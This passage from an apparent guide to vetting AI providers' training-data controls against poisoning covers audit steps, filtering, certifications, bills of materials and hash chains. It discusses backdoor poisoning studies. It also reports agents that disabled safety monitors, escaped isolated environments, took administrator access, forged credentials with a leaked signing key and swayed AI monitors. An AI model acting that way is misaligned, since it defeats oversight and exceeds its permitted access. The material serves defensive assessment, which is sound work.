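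The careless colleague is probably easier to find. A single change to a pretraining dataset can involve millions of documents, too many for anyone to read, so the reviewer approves the script that makes the change and perhaps looks at a sample of the output. If the request is to add February's crawl, even a conscientious reviewer would probably approve it with the planted pages in it.

The audit steps for DSP-21 and DSP-23 both include verifying access controls, but neither set mentions a second approver. Access is among the easiest things to test. The assessor can ask for a list of every account that can write to the data, including those that scripts use, and compare it with the list of people whose jobs require it. The assessor can also watch somebody try to alter a file from an ordinary account, then pick ten changes from the log and ask the approvers what they looked at.

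Exceptions to policy deserve the same attention. Another control in the matrix, GRC-04, covers their approval, and the Cloud Security Alliance gives the use of unvetted training datasets as an example of such an exception. Halden's approval process would be worth much less if a third of last year's datasets had bypassed it.

### Filtering and anomaly detection

Filtering is the control most likely to remove the February pages, because it is the only one here that examines the content of every document. The provider removes duplicates, discards text that fails rules on length, language and quality, and runs classifiers to detect unwanted material. It also uses anomaly detection, which measures what is normal for the dataset, such as how often certain phrases occur together, and flags anything outside a threshold. Thousands of pages that pair one phrase with one contractor might be flagged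 if the software compared the two and the attacker hadn't varied the wording.

Planted documents are so rare that even an accurate detector mostly flags clean ones. The earlier collection of 155 million documents contained 250 planted ones. A detector that caught 90% of the planted documents and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones would flag 225 planted documents and about 1.55 million clean ones, which is too many for people to read. That is nearly 6,900 clean documents for each planted one.

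Halden could instead delete everything the detector flagged without reading it, and lose only about 1% of its data. That would leave 25 planted documents, well below the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, so even a crude filter can be worth having. But the 90% detection rate assumes a detector that suits the attack. Draganov and colleagues found no cleaning method that reliably stopped their attack, and an attacker who expected a 90% filter could plant ten times as many documents.

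The NSA calls filtering at this scale "a best-effort endeavor" and doesn't prescribe a method. Five months after it suggested adding clean data to outnumber a small number of planted examples, Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data barely changed how many planted examples an attacker needed. The NSA also suggests that abrupt, dramatic changes in a model's performance are more likely to mean an attack, and slow ones to mean *drift*, the gradual mismatch between a model and a changing world. Monitoring for these changes may miss a backdoor that waits for its trigger, because it may not cause either kind.

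The agencies give sounder advice when they say that providers should ideally show evidence, such as test results, that their filters work. Halden could run several kinds of harmless planted documents through a copy of its pipeline and report how many the filters missed. Merrow would learn more from even a poor result than from a statement that Halden uses anomaly detection.

### Which of DSP-21's ten steps a provider could fail

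The table below paraphrases the ten audit steps for DSP-21 and gives a check that Merrow's assessor could make for each.

| What the auditor verifies | What an assessor could check | Could a provider fail? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The provider validates its data sources | Approval records for a sample of sources | Yes, if records are missing, but any kind of validation counts |
| 2. Quality checks remove corrupted, biased or suspicious data | Filter settings and the number of documents removed | Only by having no checks, since "suspicious" has no definition |
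| 3. Automated monitoring looks for unusual patterns in datasets | Last year's alerts and what staff did about them | Hardly, because there is no required detection rate |
| 4. Training techniques make the model more resilient | Any experiment that measured the benefit | Hardly, because ordinary data cleaning qualifies |
| 5. Access controls prevent unauthorised changes and additions | The list of accounts, and an attempted change | Yes |
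| 6. Encryption protects data in storage and in transit | System settings | Yes, but encryption doesn't stop people with valid access |
| 7. Monitoring detects tampering during collection, storage and training | A harmless trial alteration at each stage | Yes, if the assessor runs the trial |
| 8. The incident plan covers poisoning | The plan and the record of a rehearsal | Yes |
| 9. Staff learn to recognise and report poisoning | Training records and a few interviews | Yes |
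| 10. Automated tools monitor data integrity continuously | Gaps in the tools' logs | Yes, for gaps, though not for missed tampering |

Halden could pass all ten steps with the February pages in its data. The steps mostly establish that a control exists, and they don't include taking a sample or measuring a result. Other parts of the matrix do better. For AIS-04, on secure development, the auditor obtains a full inventory of models, checks it against the training logs for missing models, and examines a representative sample. Merrow's assessor could do the same with datasets. DSP-21 doesn't rule this out, since the Cloud Security Alliance expects auditors to use professional judgment and adapt the procedures.

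*P.2.6 Confirm Integrity of AI model data*, from the software supply-chain risk framework P-SSCRM, is worded more loosely. Its three assessment questions are all open-ended. One is how the organisation tracks the provenance of its models and data. That question might start a useful conversation, but no answer would count as failing.

OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* also lists ten measures, which partly overlap with those in DSP-21. Both lists include vetting sources and detecting anomalies. OWASP adds tests of the finished model, which could reveal tampering that the data controls missed, but it leaves out encryption, staff training and an incident plan. Some of its measures have little to do with training data. For example, having a model consult retrieved documents while it answers is mainly a way to reduce invented facts.

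Two of OWASP's suggestions look doubtful as defences. It recommends watching the training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text, for signs of poisoning. A few hundred planted documents would probably be too small a share of a large training set to visibly change the average loss. OWASP also recommends federated learning, in which several parties train on their own data and share only the resulting model updates. But OWASP's *Development-time threats*, from its AI Exchange project, warns that federated learning gives poisoners more opportunities, because some participants may be malicious.

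### Separation and logging

Many people and programs handle the data before training. OWASP recommends separate areas for external data, application development, data engineering and training, with access to each limited to the people who need it. Software libraries also run in these areas, and a malicious one could alter any data it can reach. Separating the areas keeps a malicious library in application development from reaching the training set.

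The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that organisations quarantine external data on isolated machines, scan it automatically for malicious content and signs of poisoning, and move it to internal systems only after it passes. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), its summary of changes to the guidance, lists this among the March 2026 additions. The February pages contain no malware and read like ordinary correspondence, so they could easily pass the scan. Holding them for a few weeks would help only if somebody exposed them in that time.

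Logging can catch some tampering that separation misses. The provider records who read, changed or submitted data, and when, and keeps the records on a system that those people can't alter. OWASP suggests looking for suspicious changes, such as those made outside office hours. However, a routine crawl wouldn't raise an alarm, even if it collected tampered data. Logs are also of little use unless somebody follows up the alerts, which an assessor can check by choosing an old alert and asking how the provider responded.

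### AI agents as insiders

An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with little or no supervision, can work at any hour. If a provider lets agents edit the scripts that clean its data, those agents can change the training data just as an employee could. They may also interfere with the safeguards. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two agents that switched off or weakened monitoring during internal coding work that October.

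OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a more serious case from July, in which agents being tested for hacking ability escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The agents also attacked OpenAI's own research systems and had full administrator access to a cluster of research computers by 19 July.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI adds that an agent had substituted its own software for a trusted package in a shared store. Any machine that requested the package could have received and run the agent's version, although OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

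OpenAI says the agents were trying to solve their evaluation tasks. The access they gained matters for training data because an administrator can often change the data, the scripts that process it and the logs that record the change. The case also shows how controls like those above can fail. Some isolated machines needed software packages, so OpenAI let them reach a shared server, and the agents got out through it. Merrow should ask Halden which services its training environment shares with other systems.

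Agents also got around signatures by recovering a signing key that earlier agents had left in readable storage. They used it to create administrator credentials, which the server accepted as genuine. A signature on a dataset would likewise offer no protection against an agent that could read the key.

The monitoring produced warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages, and on 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the compromised server offline, fixed some of the weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July. The people who responded in early July didn't know what the messages meant. OpenAI began shutting the evaluations down only after another alert on 19 July.

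Providers can't freeze all training data in advance. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, which don't exist until training is under way, so the provider has no finished dataset to hash beforehand. OpenAI found that during one training run, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed system settings, and training reinforced this behavior. Nobody had tampered with anything, but an attacker who could write to the agents' message board might have influenced what they learned. A provider can still freeze the tasks and scoring software in advance and keep a record of the attempts.

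A sensible rule is to treat each agent as an unvetted new employee. It gets its own account and only the access its task requires, can't reach the signing keys or logs, and can't approve its own changes. OWASP similarly recommends separate roles for writing, reviewing and deploying the material that shapes an agent's behaviour, including the human feedback used in training.

The reviewer of a dataset change should probably be a person. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes Hjalmar Wijk, chief scientist at METR, a nonprofit that investigated the incident. Wijk said METR's AI analysis, which used models similar to the rogue agents, was "very credulous" and often swayed by those agents' reasoning. An agent that reviews another agent's change to a dataset could be just as easy to persuade.

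### What OpenAI has said about its own controls

OpenAI's plan after the incident deals mostly with containment. It includes stricter network isolation, regular automated attacks on its own research systems, and monitoring of agents' written reasoning, with the aim of notifying staff within 30 minutes of anything worrying. It also includes better identification and filtering of synthetic data that could introduce or reinforce bad behaviour. This is relevant to tampering because traits can pass from one model to another through synthetic text. But OpenAI gives no figure for how much of this data its filters catch, so customers have little basis for judging how well the filtering works.

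Outside confirmation is also limited. OpenAI invited two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but nearly all the data they analysed came from 7 to 13 July, and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure was outside their scope. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI set the terms. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings. Customers therefore depend on OpenAI and its paid advisers for confirmation about the administrator access, the part of the incident most relevant to training data.

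### Quarantine and retraining

Suppose a researcher reports the February pages in September. Halden should withdraw the model or restrict its use, then search its provenance records for every dataset that contains the pages and every model it trained on them. The search must include models trained on synthetic text from an affected model. Halden should then isolate the affected models, remove the pages, retrain from a saved copy that predates the pages, and test the result.

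If the pages were scattered throughout pretraining, there may be no earlier copy of the model worth going back to, and Halden would have to start training again at great expense. It could instead try to train the behaviour away, as Souly and colleagues did, but they knew exactly what they had planted. Halden could study the pages it had found, but it couldn't be sure that it had found all of them.

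Finding every copy of a model can also take longer than expected. OpenAI reported that it had locked down the weights of the model family involved in the July incident by 23 July, then found another saved copy still running and shut it down on 29 July. It also had to stop work on models derived from the main one.

At this stage, Halden can use the hash from 3 March to confirm that the dataset in its archive is the one it trained on. It can then count the planted pages and rebuild the dataset without them. Halden can do these things only if it has kept the dataset.

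DSP-21 requires the incident plan to cover detection, investigation and remediation. Elsewhere in the matrix, the Cloud Security Alliance has auditors verify that providers retest a model after fixing it. Merrow could also ask Halden to name every model it trained on a given source, and measure how long Halden takes to answer. Merrow should also ask who at Halden has the authority to withdraw a model that is making money.

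Orrin can take its model off the public repository, but it can't remove the copy on Merrow's rented machines. Merrow would have to hear about the problem, replace the weights itself and repeat its fine-tuning.

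## Evidence on paper: questionnaires, audit reports and bills of materials

Most of the checks above require access to Halden's systems, which Halden probably won't give to a customer of Merrow's size. Suppose Halden instead sends a completed questionnaire, a system card, an audit report, a certificate and a summary of security tests. Orrin has only a two-page model card, but offers to answer any questions Merrow sends. For each document, Merrow has to work out who wrote it, who checked it and what they looked at.

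### Questionnaires and model cards

The AI-CAIQ is the questionnaire for the AI Controls Matrix. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) puts the current version at 320 questions. Providers can use it to assess themselves and customers to assess a vendor, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025). Two general supplier questionnaires also contain questions about AI: the SIG, from the membership body Shared Assessments, and the HECVAT, which universities send to vendors.

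The provider's staff usually write the answers in questionnaires, audit reports and bills of materials, and nobody outside the company has to check them. Merrow may also learn very little from a true answer. Halden can honestly say yes to a question about detecting poisoned data if it runs any filter. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*, a company seeking that designation can answer yes for a control with minor gaps, as long as it documents them with a plan and a target date. Merrow should ask for this documentation along with the answers.

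Some questionnaire answers only point to other documents. In responses published by the OECD, Anthropic answered a question about training and data collection by referring readers to its Transparency Hub. For a question about copyright, it also cited its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This is a reasonable way to avoid repetition, but such an answer gives a customer no evidence beyond what the cited documents contain.

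Merrow will learn more from questions that ask for a date or a record, such as "When did you first hash this model's training data?", than from questions Halden can answer with a yes. If nobody at Halden knows the date, that is also useful for Merrow to know.

A model card is a provider's own description of a model, and a system card usually also covers the safeguards around it. Outsiders sometimes grade these descriptions. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, awarded Anthropic a point for disclosing its web crawler's name and how site owners can opt out. The point was for disclosure and doesn't show whether the crawler picked up planted text. A card may also be out of date, since a provider normally writes it for a model's release and may not learn of tampering until later.

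### SOC 2 reports

In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm tests a service provider's controls. The provider describes its own system, lists its controls and chooses which of five criteria the auditor will apply, although security is compulsory. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single day, and a Type II report also covers how effectively they operated over a period.

In METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), the auditor concluded that METR had designed its controls suitably as of 1 August 2025, and that they would achieve their purpose if they operated effectively. The auditor gave no opinion on whether the controls operated effectively.

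In Iterative's *A Type 2 Independent Service Auditor’s Report* (2024), the auditor found that the controls at Iterative, which makes data tools for machine learning, worked from 9 September to 9 December 2024. But the auditor assumed that Iterative's suppliers and customers had effective controls of their own, and the report doesn't disclose what the suppliers' controls were. If Halden's report makes the same assumption about a data-labelling contractor, Halden's auditor may never have looked at the contractor.

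The scope matters even more. OpenAI's latest Type 2 report runs from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 and covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, according to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*. It omits the fifth criterion, processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, the examination covers the API, through which developers use its models, and its ChatGPT business services. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight enterprise products and no training system. Some controls, such as staff logins, may protect both the products and the training systems, and a customer can check this in the report's system description.

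A report with that scope could be entirely clean despite the July incident. The period it covers ended before agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's research computers, and those computers are not among the listed products.

Anthropic's certifications also centre on customer services. Anthropic lists SOC 2 Type I and Type II, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 in a help article about commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API. Texas certified Claude for state use in April 2026, and the Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) describes the service as a managed deployment of Claude for organisations. Neither description mentions the systems that collect or clean training data.

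### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to manage AI risks. Private certification bodies do the audits, rather than the standards body itself. According to CEPA, a policy think tank, AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM held certificates by 2026.

Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* notes that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". The standard has an annex of suggested controls, some of them on data quality and provenance, and each organisation's *statement of applicability* records which ones it applies. A provider could therefore identify poisoning as a risk, choose modest measures, document the decision and still be certified. Merrow should ask for the statement as well as the certificate.

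Scopes differ a good deal between companies. OpenAI's scope covers its consumer and business products and its models, in its role as both producer and provider of AI, so it comes much closer to covering training than the company's SOC 2 report does. Anthropic (2025) says its certificate validates a framework for managing AI risks, including processes for the design and development of AI systems. It is unclear from either description whether an auditor examined the controls on training data.

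IBM's ISO 42001 certificate covers the management system behind its Granite language models, which anyone can download. *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, by Gauthier and Leist, reports that the process took under three months and found no failures to meet the standard. It also reports that IBM tracks the source details and licences of more than 2.7 petabytes of training data. Auditors could not have read that much data in three months, so the certificate is evidence of how IBM manages the data, not of what the data contains. IBM also signs its models, which Gauthier and Leist say goes beyond what certification requires.

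Other certificates cover services that run models. Google's covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, and a separate Microsoft announcement adds Security Copilot and the models Microsoft hosts on Azure, including OpenAI's. AWS's certificate covers four services, including Bedrock, where customers can use models from several companies. If Merrow reached Halden's model through a cloud company, that company's certificate would not replace evidence from Halden.

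A scope list can also include a service but exclude some of the people who work on it. AWS's *ISO and CSA STAR Certified*, which concerns other standards, includes Amazon Augmented AI, a service for human review of machine-learning output, but excludes the public and vendor workforces who may do the reviewing. Merrow should look for a similar exclusion if contractors wrote or graded Halden's fine-tuning data.

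Clean results seem to be common among large companies. AWS had no findings in its November 2025 follow-up audit, and Copilot's latest recertification had no failures or suggested improvements, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*. But in *Certificate* (2026), a quality-management certificate that Google publishes, EY CertifyPoint disclaims "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization" because it examined only a sample.

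### STAR for AI, AIUC-1 and red-team summaries

The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR Registry is a public list of companies' security assessments. The Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes two levels for AI services. At Level 1, a company publishes its own answers to the AI-CAIQ questionnaire, without an outside audit. It can also have an AI system score the answers to earn a badge called Valid-AI-ted. The Alliance says the score reflects completeness, clarity and governance maturity, so a well-written false answer could presumably earn the badge.

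Level 2 requires an independent assessment that extends an ISO 27001, ISO 42001 or SOC 2 audit to the AI Controls Matrix. Microsoft and Zendesk were the first to achieve it. Level 2 is probably the most relevant credential Halden could offer, because the matrix has controls on provenance, poisoning and data integrity. But some of the audit steps for those controls are very hard to fail, and the assessment covers only the services the company submits.

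Registry listings can rest on different kinds of evidence. OpenAI says the registry has "evaluated" its API and business services, but the badge on the same page reads "Self-Assessment". OpenAI also describes the listing in terms of cloud security, so the listing may rest on the Cloud Security Alliance's older cloud questionnaire. The Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) shows an ISO 42001 entry but no AI-CAIQ. Merrow should read Halden's entry before giving it any credit.

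AIUC-1 is a newer certification for AI agents, based on a third-party assessment. The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR Registry began recognising it in July 2026 (Lagonsin, 2026, *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*). Bregkou compared AIUC-1 with the 247 controls in the AI Controls Matrix and found that it fully matched 70, partly matched 73 and lacked 104. AIUC-1's designers left 97 of the missing controls to standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. The other seven include one on the relevance of training data and one on a bill of materials for the service.

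Merrow could seek AIUC-1 certification for its own assistant, and might well get it without anyone examining Halden's datasets. Neither OpenAI's security page nor Anthropic's help article lists AIUC-1 as a credential.

A *red team* attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Its members may be employees, contractors or government testers, and the provider usually writes the summary that customers see. By May 2026 every major US frontier lab had agreed to voluntary government testing before release, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The government had completed more than 40 assessments of models' security and capabilities.

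A red-team summary that reports no serious findings can be honest even if the testers never typed the trigger or attacked something other than the training-data controls. Red-team exercises include breaking into Halden's customer accounts, persuading the model to give dangerous advice and slipping a document past Halden's data filters, but only the last tests a control on training data. Merrow should ask what the team was allowed to attack, how long it had and what it failed to break.

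### The G7 bill of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components, so that when someone finds a flaw in one, users can tell whether their software contains that component. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *SBOM for AI: Minimum Elements*, which extends the idea to models and datasets. It supplements CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which applies to all software and asks SBOM authors to mark unknown information explicitly.

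The G7 document groups its fields into seven clusters. The metadata cluster identifies the list itself, including its author, date and signature. The system cluster covers the components of the whole product and how data flows between them. The models cluster covers each model's producer, version, hash, training methods and parent models. The other four cover datasets, infrastructure, security and performance indicators.

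The dataset cluster has ten fields: name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, dependencies and licence. If Halden filled them in accurately for the collection it froze on 3 March, four would bear on tampering:

- *Hash.* Halden would give the value it computed on 3 March. Merrow couldn't recompute it without the dataset. But if a researcher later published the hash of a compromised dataset, Merrow could look for a match.
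- *Provenance.* This covers the data's origin, creator, collection method, processing and labelling, and for synthetic data the method that produced it. As with Halden's internal records, an accurate entry would not make the planted pages stand out.
- *Statistical properties.* The examples are measures such as the mean and variance. A few thousand planted pages among 155 million documents would hardly move them.
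- *Dependencies.* Halden would name the software that created or changed the dataset, and any dataset from which it largely derives. If somebody found malicious code in a download tool, Merrow could see whether Halden had used it.

Merrow would also need the models cluster to trace Orrin's synthetic data. A dataset entry could describe how Orrin generated the text without naming the model that wrote it, but a description of the origins of Orrin's own model should include any model it was distilled from, meaning any model whose output Orrin trained it on.

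The security cluster has four fields: controls, compliance with standards, a link to the producer's security policy, and links to records of known vulnerabilities. The G7 group gives curation of training data as an example of a control but sets no test for whether the curation works. The compliance field would mostly repeat the certificates Merrow already has.

The author's signature doesn't make the entries correct, and a company other than the model's producer may have compiled them.

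The minimum elements are voluntary, and the group says that a bill of materials "by itself is not sufficient" to improve security along the supply chain. Users have to connect it to other tools, such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories. A bill of materials is therefore useful against poisoned data mainly after somebody has found the problem and published a name or hash to search for.

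### Supply of and demand for these lists

In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) found that the technology for making AI bills of materials is ahead of any agreement on what to put in them. SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main formats for software bills of materials, can already describe models and datasets. Several companies sell tools for making AI bills of materials, and there are at least two open-source projects. Friedman and Leiserson also know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep such lists internally.

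They doubt that the G7 document can serve as a minimum, partly because it is voluntary. They also think some fields, including the one for security controls, are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently, and they object that the G7 group didn't draw on a broad range of outside participants. They propose a shorter set of 21 fields as a starting point for discussion.

Friedman and Leiserson also separate dataset fields that companies could record consistently now, such as name, version, supplier and licence, from those that need more work, which are the data's origin, the datasets it derives from, its country of origin and its processing history. The fields that need more work are mostly the ones Merrow would need to investigate tampering. Many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so lists for the most widely used models will often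 have gaps in these fields. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the fields and have providers mark the gaps as known unknowns.

They describe demand-side incentives as immature. Customers struggle to ask for useful information when nobody agrees on which fields to include, and toolmakers don't know what to build. One way to start is to require providers to keep an inventory and answer questions about it, but not to hand it over. The payment-card industry already requires an inventory of software components without prescribing its details.

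Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that under that approach, customers must accept the provider's statement that the records exist and are adequate. But if full lists were required immediately, each customer might demand a different version. Friedman and Leiserson recommend developing the standard and the demand for it together. Their model legislation would give officials 540 days to define the fields and another 180 to put them into contract rules. Merrow has to choose a model sooner than that, but it can already ask Halden and Orrin questions that only a provider with an inventory could answer.

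### From a clean report to clean data

Suppose Halden's SOC 2 Type II report is clean, and Merrow's managers want to conclude that nobody tampered with the training data. That conclusion depends on all of the following premises.

1. *The auditor did the work.* In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance, of fabricating SOC 2 and ISO 27001 evidence and using auditors who rubber-stamped reports, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Delve denied issuing fake reports and said that independent licensed auditors issue the final opinions, as TechInformed reported. Merrow can at least ask the audit firm to confirm that it issued Halden's report.
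2. *The scope included the training systems.* Halden's auditor may have examined only the service that answers customers' requests. Even if the scope included training, it may have left out suppliers.
3. *The period was the right one.* Halden trained its model in May. A report covering January to June would include the training run and the February crawl, but not a public dataset that Halden downloaded two years earlier.
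4. *The auditor tested controls against tampering.* Halden chose the controls in its report. They could all concern logins, backups and customer privacy.
5. *The controls always worked.* Auditors test samples and offer "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute. If ten of 1,000 dataset changes bypassed approval and the auditor sampled 25, there is about a 78% chance that the sample contained none of the ten.
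6. *Working controls keep out all tampered data.* They don't. Halden's crawler, filters, approval process and hash checks could all have worked as designed on the February pages.

Merrow can investigate the first five by reading the report closely and questioning Halden or its auditor. The last is false regardless of their answers, so the conclusion doesn't follow even from a thorough audit with the right scope.

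A clean report may still shift the odds slightly. Say Merrow initially puts the chance of tampering at 2%, and expects a clean report 95% of the time if nobody tampered with the data and 90% of the time if somebody did. These figures are invented, but a large gap between the last two would be hard to justify, since an auditor can easily miss tampering. After a clean report, the chance of tampering is

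(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 1.9%

With the same figures, a report that wasn't clean would raise the chance to about 3.9%, so Merrow should read the auditor's exceptions first. The report is much better evidence of how carefully Halden runs the audited service, which Merrow also needs to know before it sends Halden its tenants' emails.

### What providers may reasonably keep secret

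Halden will probably refuse to list its data sources, and it has some good reasons. Its choice and mixture of data may help make its model better than a rival's. Detailed disclosure could also help an attacker. Graf and colleagues were able to estimate how often planted comments survive cleaning because they had a public pipeline for their tests, and an attacker with a copy of Halden's filters could keep rewriting a page until it passed. Halden may also fear lawsuits. Authors and publishers have sued AI companies over training data, and a list of sources would show them where to look for their work.

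These reasons don't justify withholding everything. Filter settings and future crawl dates would help an attacker, but the number of dataset changes that skipped approval last year probably wouldn't. A competitor would learn little about Halden's data mixture from the date of its first hash. The copyright concern is harder to resolve, because it gives a provider a reason not to keep detailed records. Merrow can accept Halden's refusal to publish its list of sources, as long as Halden keeps one.

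One compromise is inspection under a confidentiality agreement. Merrow's assessor could read the records at Halden's office, choose twenty documents to trace and leave without copies. Providers already share audit reports on restricted terms. METR's auditor limited its report to METR, users of its platform and certain other parties, and OpenAI gives its latest SOC 2 report only to authenticated users. A confidentiality agreement gives a provider less reassurance about copyright, since a court might order the assessor to disclose what they saw.

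An independent auditor could examine the records on behalf of many customers at once and report only the results, such as how many documents it traced or how many planted test documents got past the filters. Friedman and Leiserson similarly suggest that a European company worried about privacy could ask for attestations, certifications or third-party assessments instead of full details of the data. But the provider usually pays the auditor and sets the scope, much as OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation. It would help if customers agreed on the tests beforehand and the auditor, not Halden, picked the samples.

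Orrin may not be able to afford any of this. CEPA warns that small vendors may struggle to pay consultants and auditors, so Orrin's lack of certificates is weak evidence of poor controls. An Orrin engineer could share a screen for an afternoon and trace the same twenty documents, and Merrow would learn more about Orrin's data from that than from an ISO certificate.

The table below shows how well each kind of document supports three claims that Merrow might want to make. It omits the claim that this particular model is free of tampering, because none of the documents can establish that.

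| Evidence | Who checks it | Controls on training data exist | Those controls worked over a period | Where this model's data came from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questionnaire answers | Usually nobody | Provider's word | Provider's word | Provider's word, if a question asks |
| Valid-AI-ted badge | An AI system that scores the answers | Provider's word | No | No |
| Model or system card | Usually nobody | Provider's word, if the card covers them | No | Usually only in general terms |
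| SOC 2 Type I | Accounting firm | Yes, if in scope, but only their design on one day | No | No |
| SOC 2 Type II | Accounting firm | Yes, if in scope | Yes, for the controls tested, within the limits of sampling | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Certification body | Partly; check the scope and statement of applicability | Weak evidence, from repeat audits | No |
| STAR for AI Level 2 | Independent assessor | Yes, if training is in scope | Depends on the type of audit | No |
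| AIUC-1 certificate | Independent assessor | Partly, but the focus is on the agent | Weak evidence | No |
| Red-team summary | Testers, though the provider usually writes the summary | Only if the team attacked the data pipeline | No | No |
| Bill of materials | Often nobody, though anyone with the files can check the hashes | Provider's word | No | Yes, as far as the provider knows and discloses it |

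## Cryptographic records and proofs of training

Most of the documents a provider can send are based on records that the provider keeps and could rewrite. Cryptography can expose a rewritten record, and some newer methods can also show that a training run used the data the provider declared. These methods differ in how much a customer must still take on trust and in how large a model they have worked on.

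### Hash chains

A *hash chain* is a log in which each entry depends on the one before it. Suppose Halden trains a model on three batches of documents. To keep the sums small, let the numbers 41, 17 and 68 stand in for the hashes of the batches, and start the log at 5. Each new entry is

(7 × previous entry + batch number) mod 97

where "mod 97" means the remainder after dividing by 97. The three entries come to 76, 64 and 31, and Halden sends the last one to Merrow.

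A month later, somebody swaps the second batch for one whose number is 23. Anyone who recomputes the log from the stored batches now gets 76, 70 and 73. The last entry has changed even though nobody touched the third batch, so an auditor needs only Merrow's number to tell that the stored data isn't what Halden logged.

A cheater could defeat this toy version by also replacing the third batch with one numbered 26, which brings the last entry back to 31. Real logs use a function such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs. Nobody knows a practical way to find a batch that produces a chosen output.

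The example works only because Merrow holds a copy of the 31. If Halden had the only copy, it could swap the batch, recompute the log and present a consistent record ending in 73. A *digital signature*, which only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check, wouldn't help, because Halden could sign the new log with the same key. The last entry has to be kept outside Halden's control, for example by a customer, by an auditor or in a public append-only log.

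*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a training log of this kind. Each entry contains the step number, the IDs of the documents in the batch, some test results and a hash of the updated weights. The log commits to the dataset through the document IDs, so someone could alter a document and keep its ID unless the IDs depend on the text. Merrow should ask whether Halden's log hashes the documents or only their IDs.

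They also use a *Merkle tree*, which reduces a dataset to one hash. The provider hashes every document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. It can publish only the root and later prove that a document was in the dataset by revealing the neighbouring hashes on the path from that document to the root. For a collection of 155 million documents, the proof requires 28 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

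A hash chain protects an honest provider against anyone who edits the data after the provider has logged it. It also stops a dishonest provider from changing its records later. But the records can be false from the start. Halden, for example, could log three batches and train on four. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their log shows only that nobody has altered the record, not that the training happened as recorded.

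### Signed claims about a model file

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes attaching claims about training to the model file. The developer lists the dataset versions, training scripts, software environment, settings and hardware, along with a hash of the training logs. It records these claims using in-toto, a standard format for statements about how software was built, and signs them with a tool called Sigstore. The signed statement includes a hash of the model file, so an impostor can't attach the developer's claims to an altered model.

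On the customer's side, a program called a promotion gate examines each model before it enters trusted systems. It checks any signatures, scans for malicious code, and then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. In one example, a team downloads a model with no identified signer, in a file format that can run code as it loads. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing, so the team can ask for a signature or a safer format. Merrow could apply the same rule to Orrin, which has so far supplied only a two-page model card.

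The proposal is a position paper with a plan for testing the gate but no results yet, so it is unclear how often the gate would delay a good model or how often busy staff would override it.

Signed claims protect Merrow from a stranger who uploads a tampered model under Orrin's name, provided Orrin is honest and Merrow knows which signer to expect. An impostor can still produce a valid signature with its own key. A dishonest Orrin could sign a false dataset hash, and the signature would only make it harder for Orrin to deny the claim later. Signing helps even less with Halden's hosted model, because Merrow never receives the file and can't compute its hash. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that integrity checks can't rule out backdoors.

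### Training witnesses

A signed claim would be worth more if something other than the developer's word connected it to the training. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, run a program alongside the training that records each update to the weights and reruns a random sample of them:

1. Before an update, the program records a compact summary of the weights, a summary of the training software's internal state, and hashes of the batch.
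2. The trainer performs the update, and the program records summaries of the results.
3. The program uses a hash of these records to decide whether to check the update. The trainer has already committed to a result, so it can't behave well only when it knows that a check is coming.
4. If the program selects the update, it repeats the calculation with the declared batch and compares the results.

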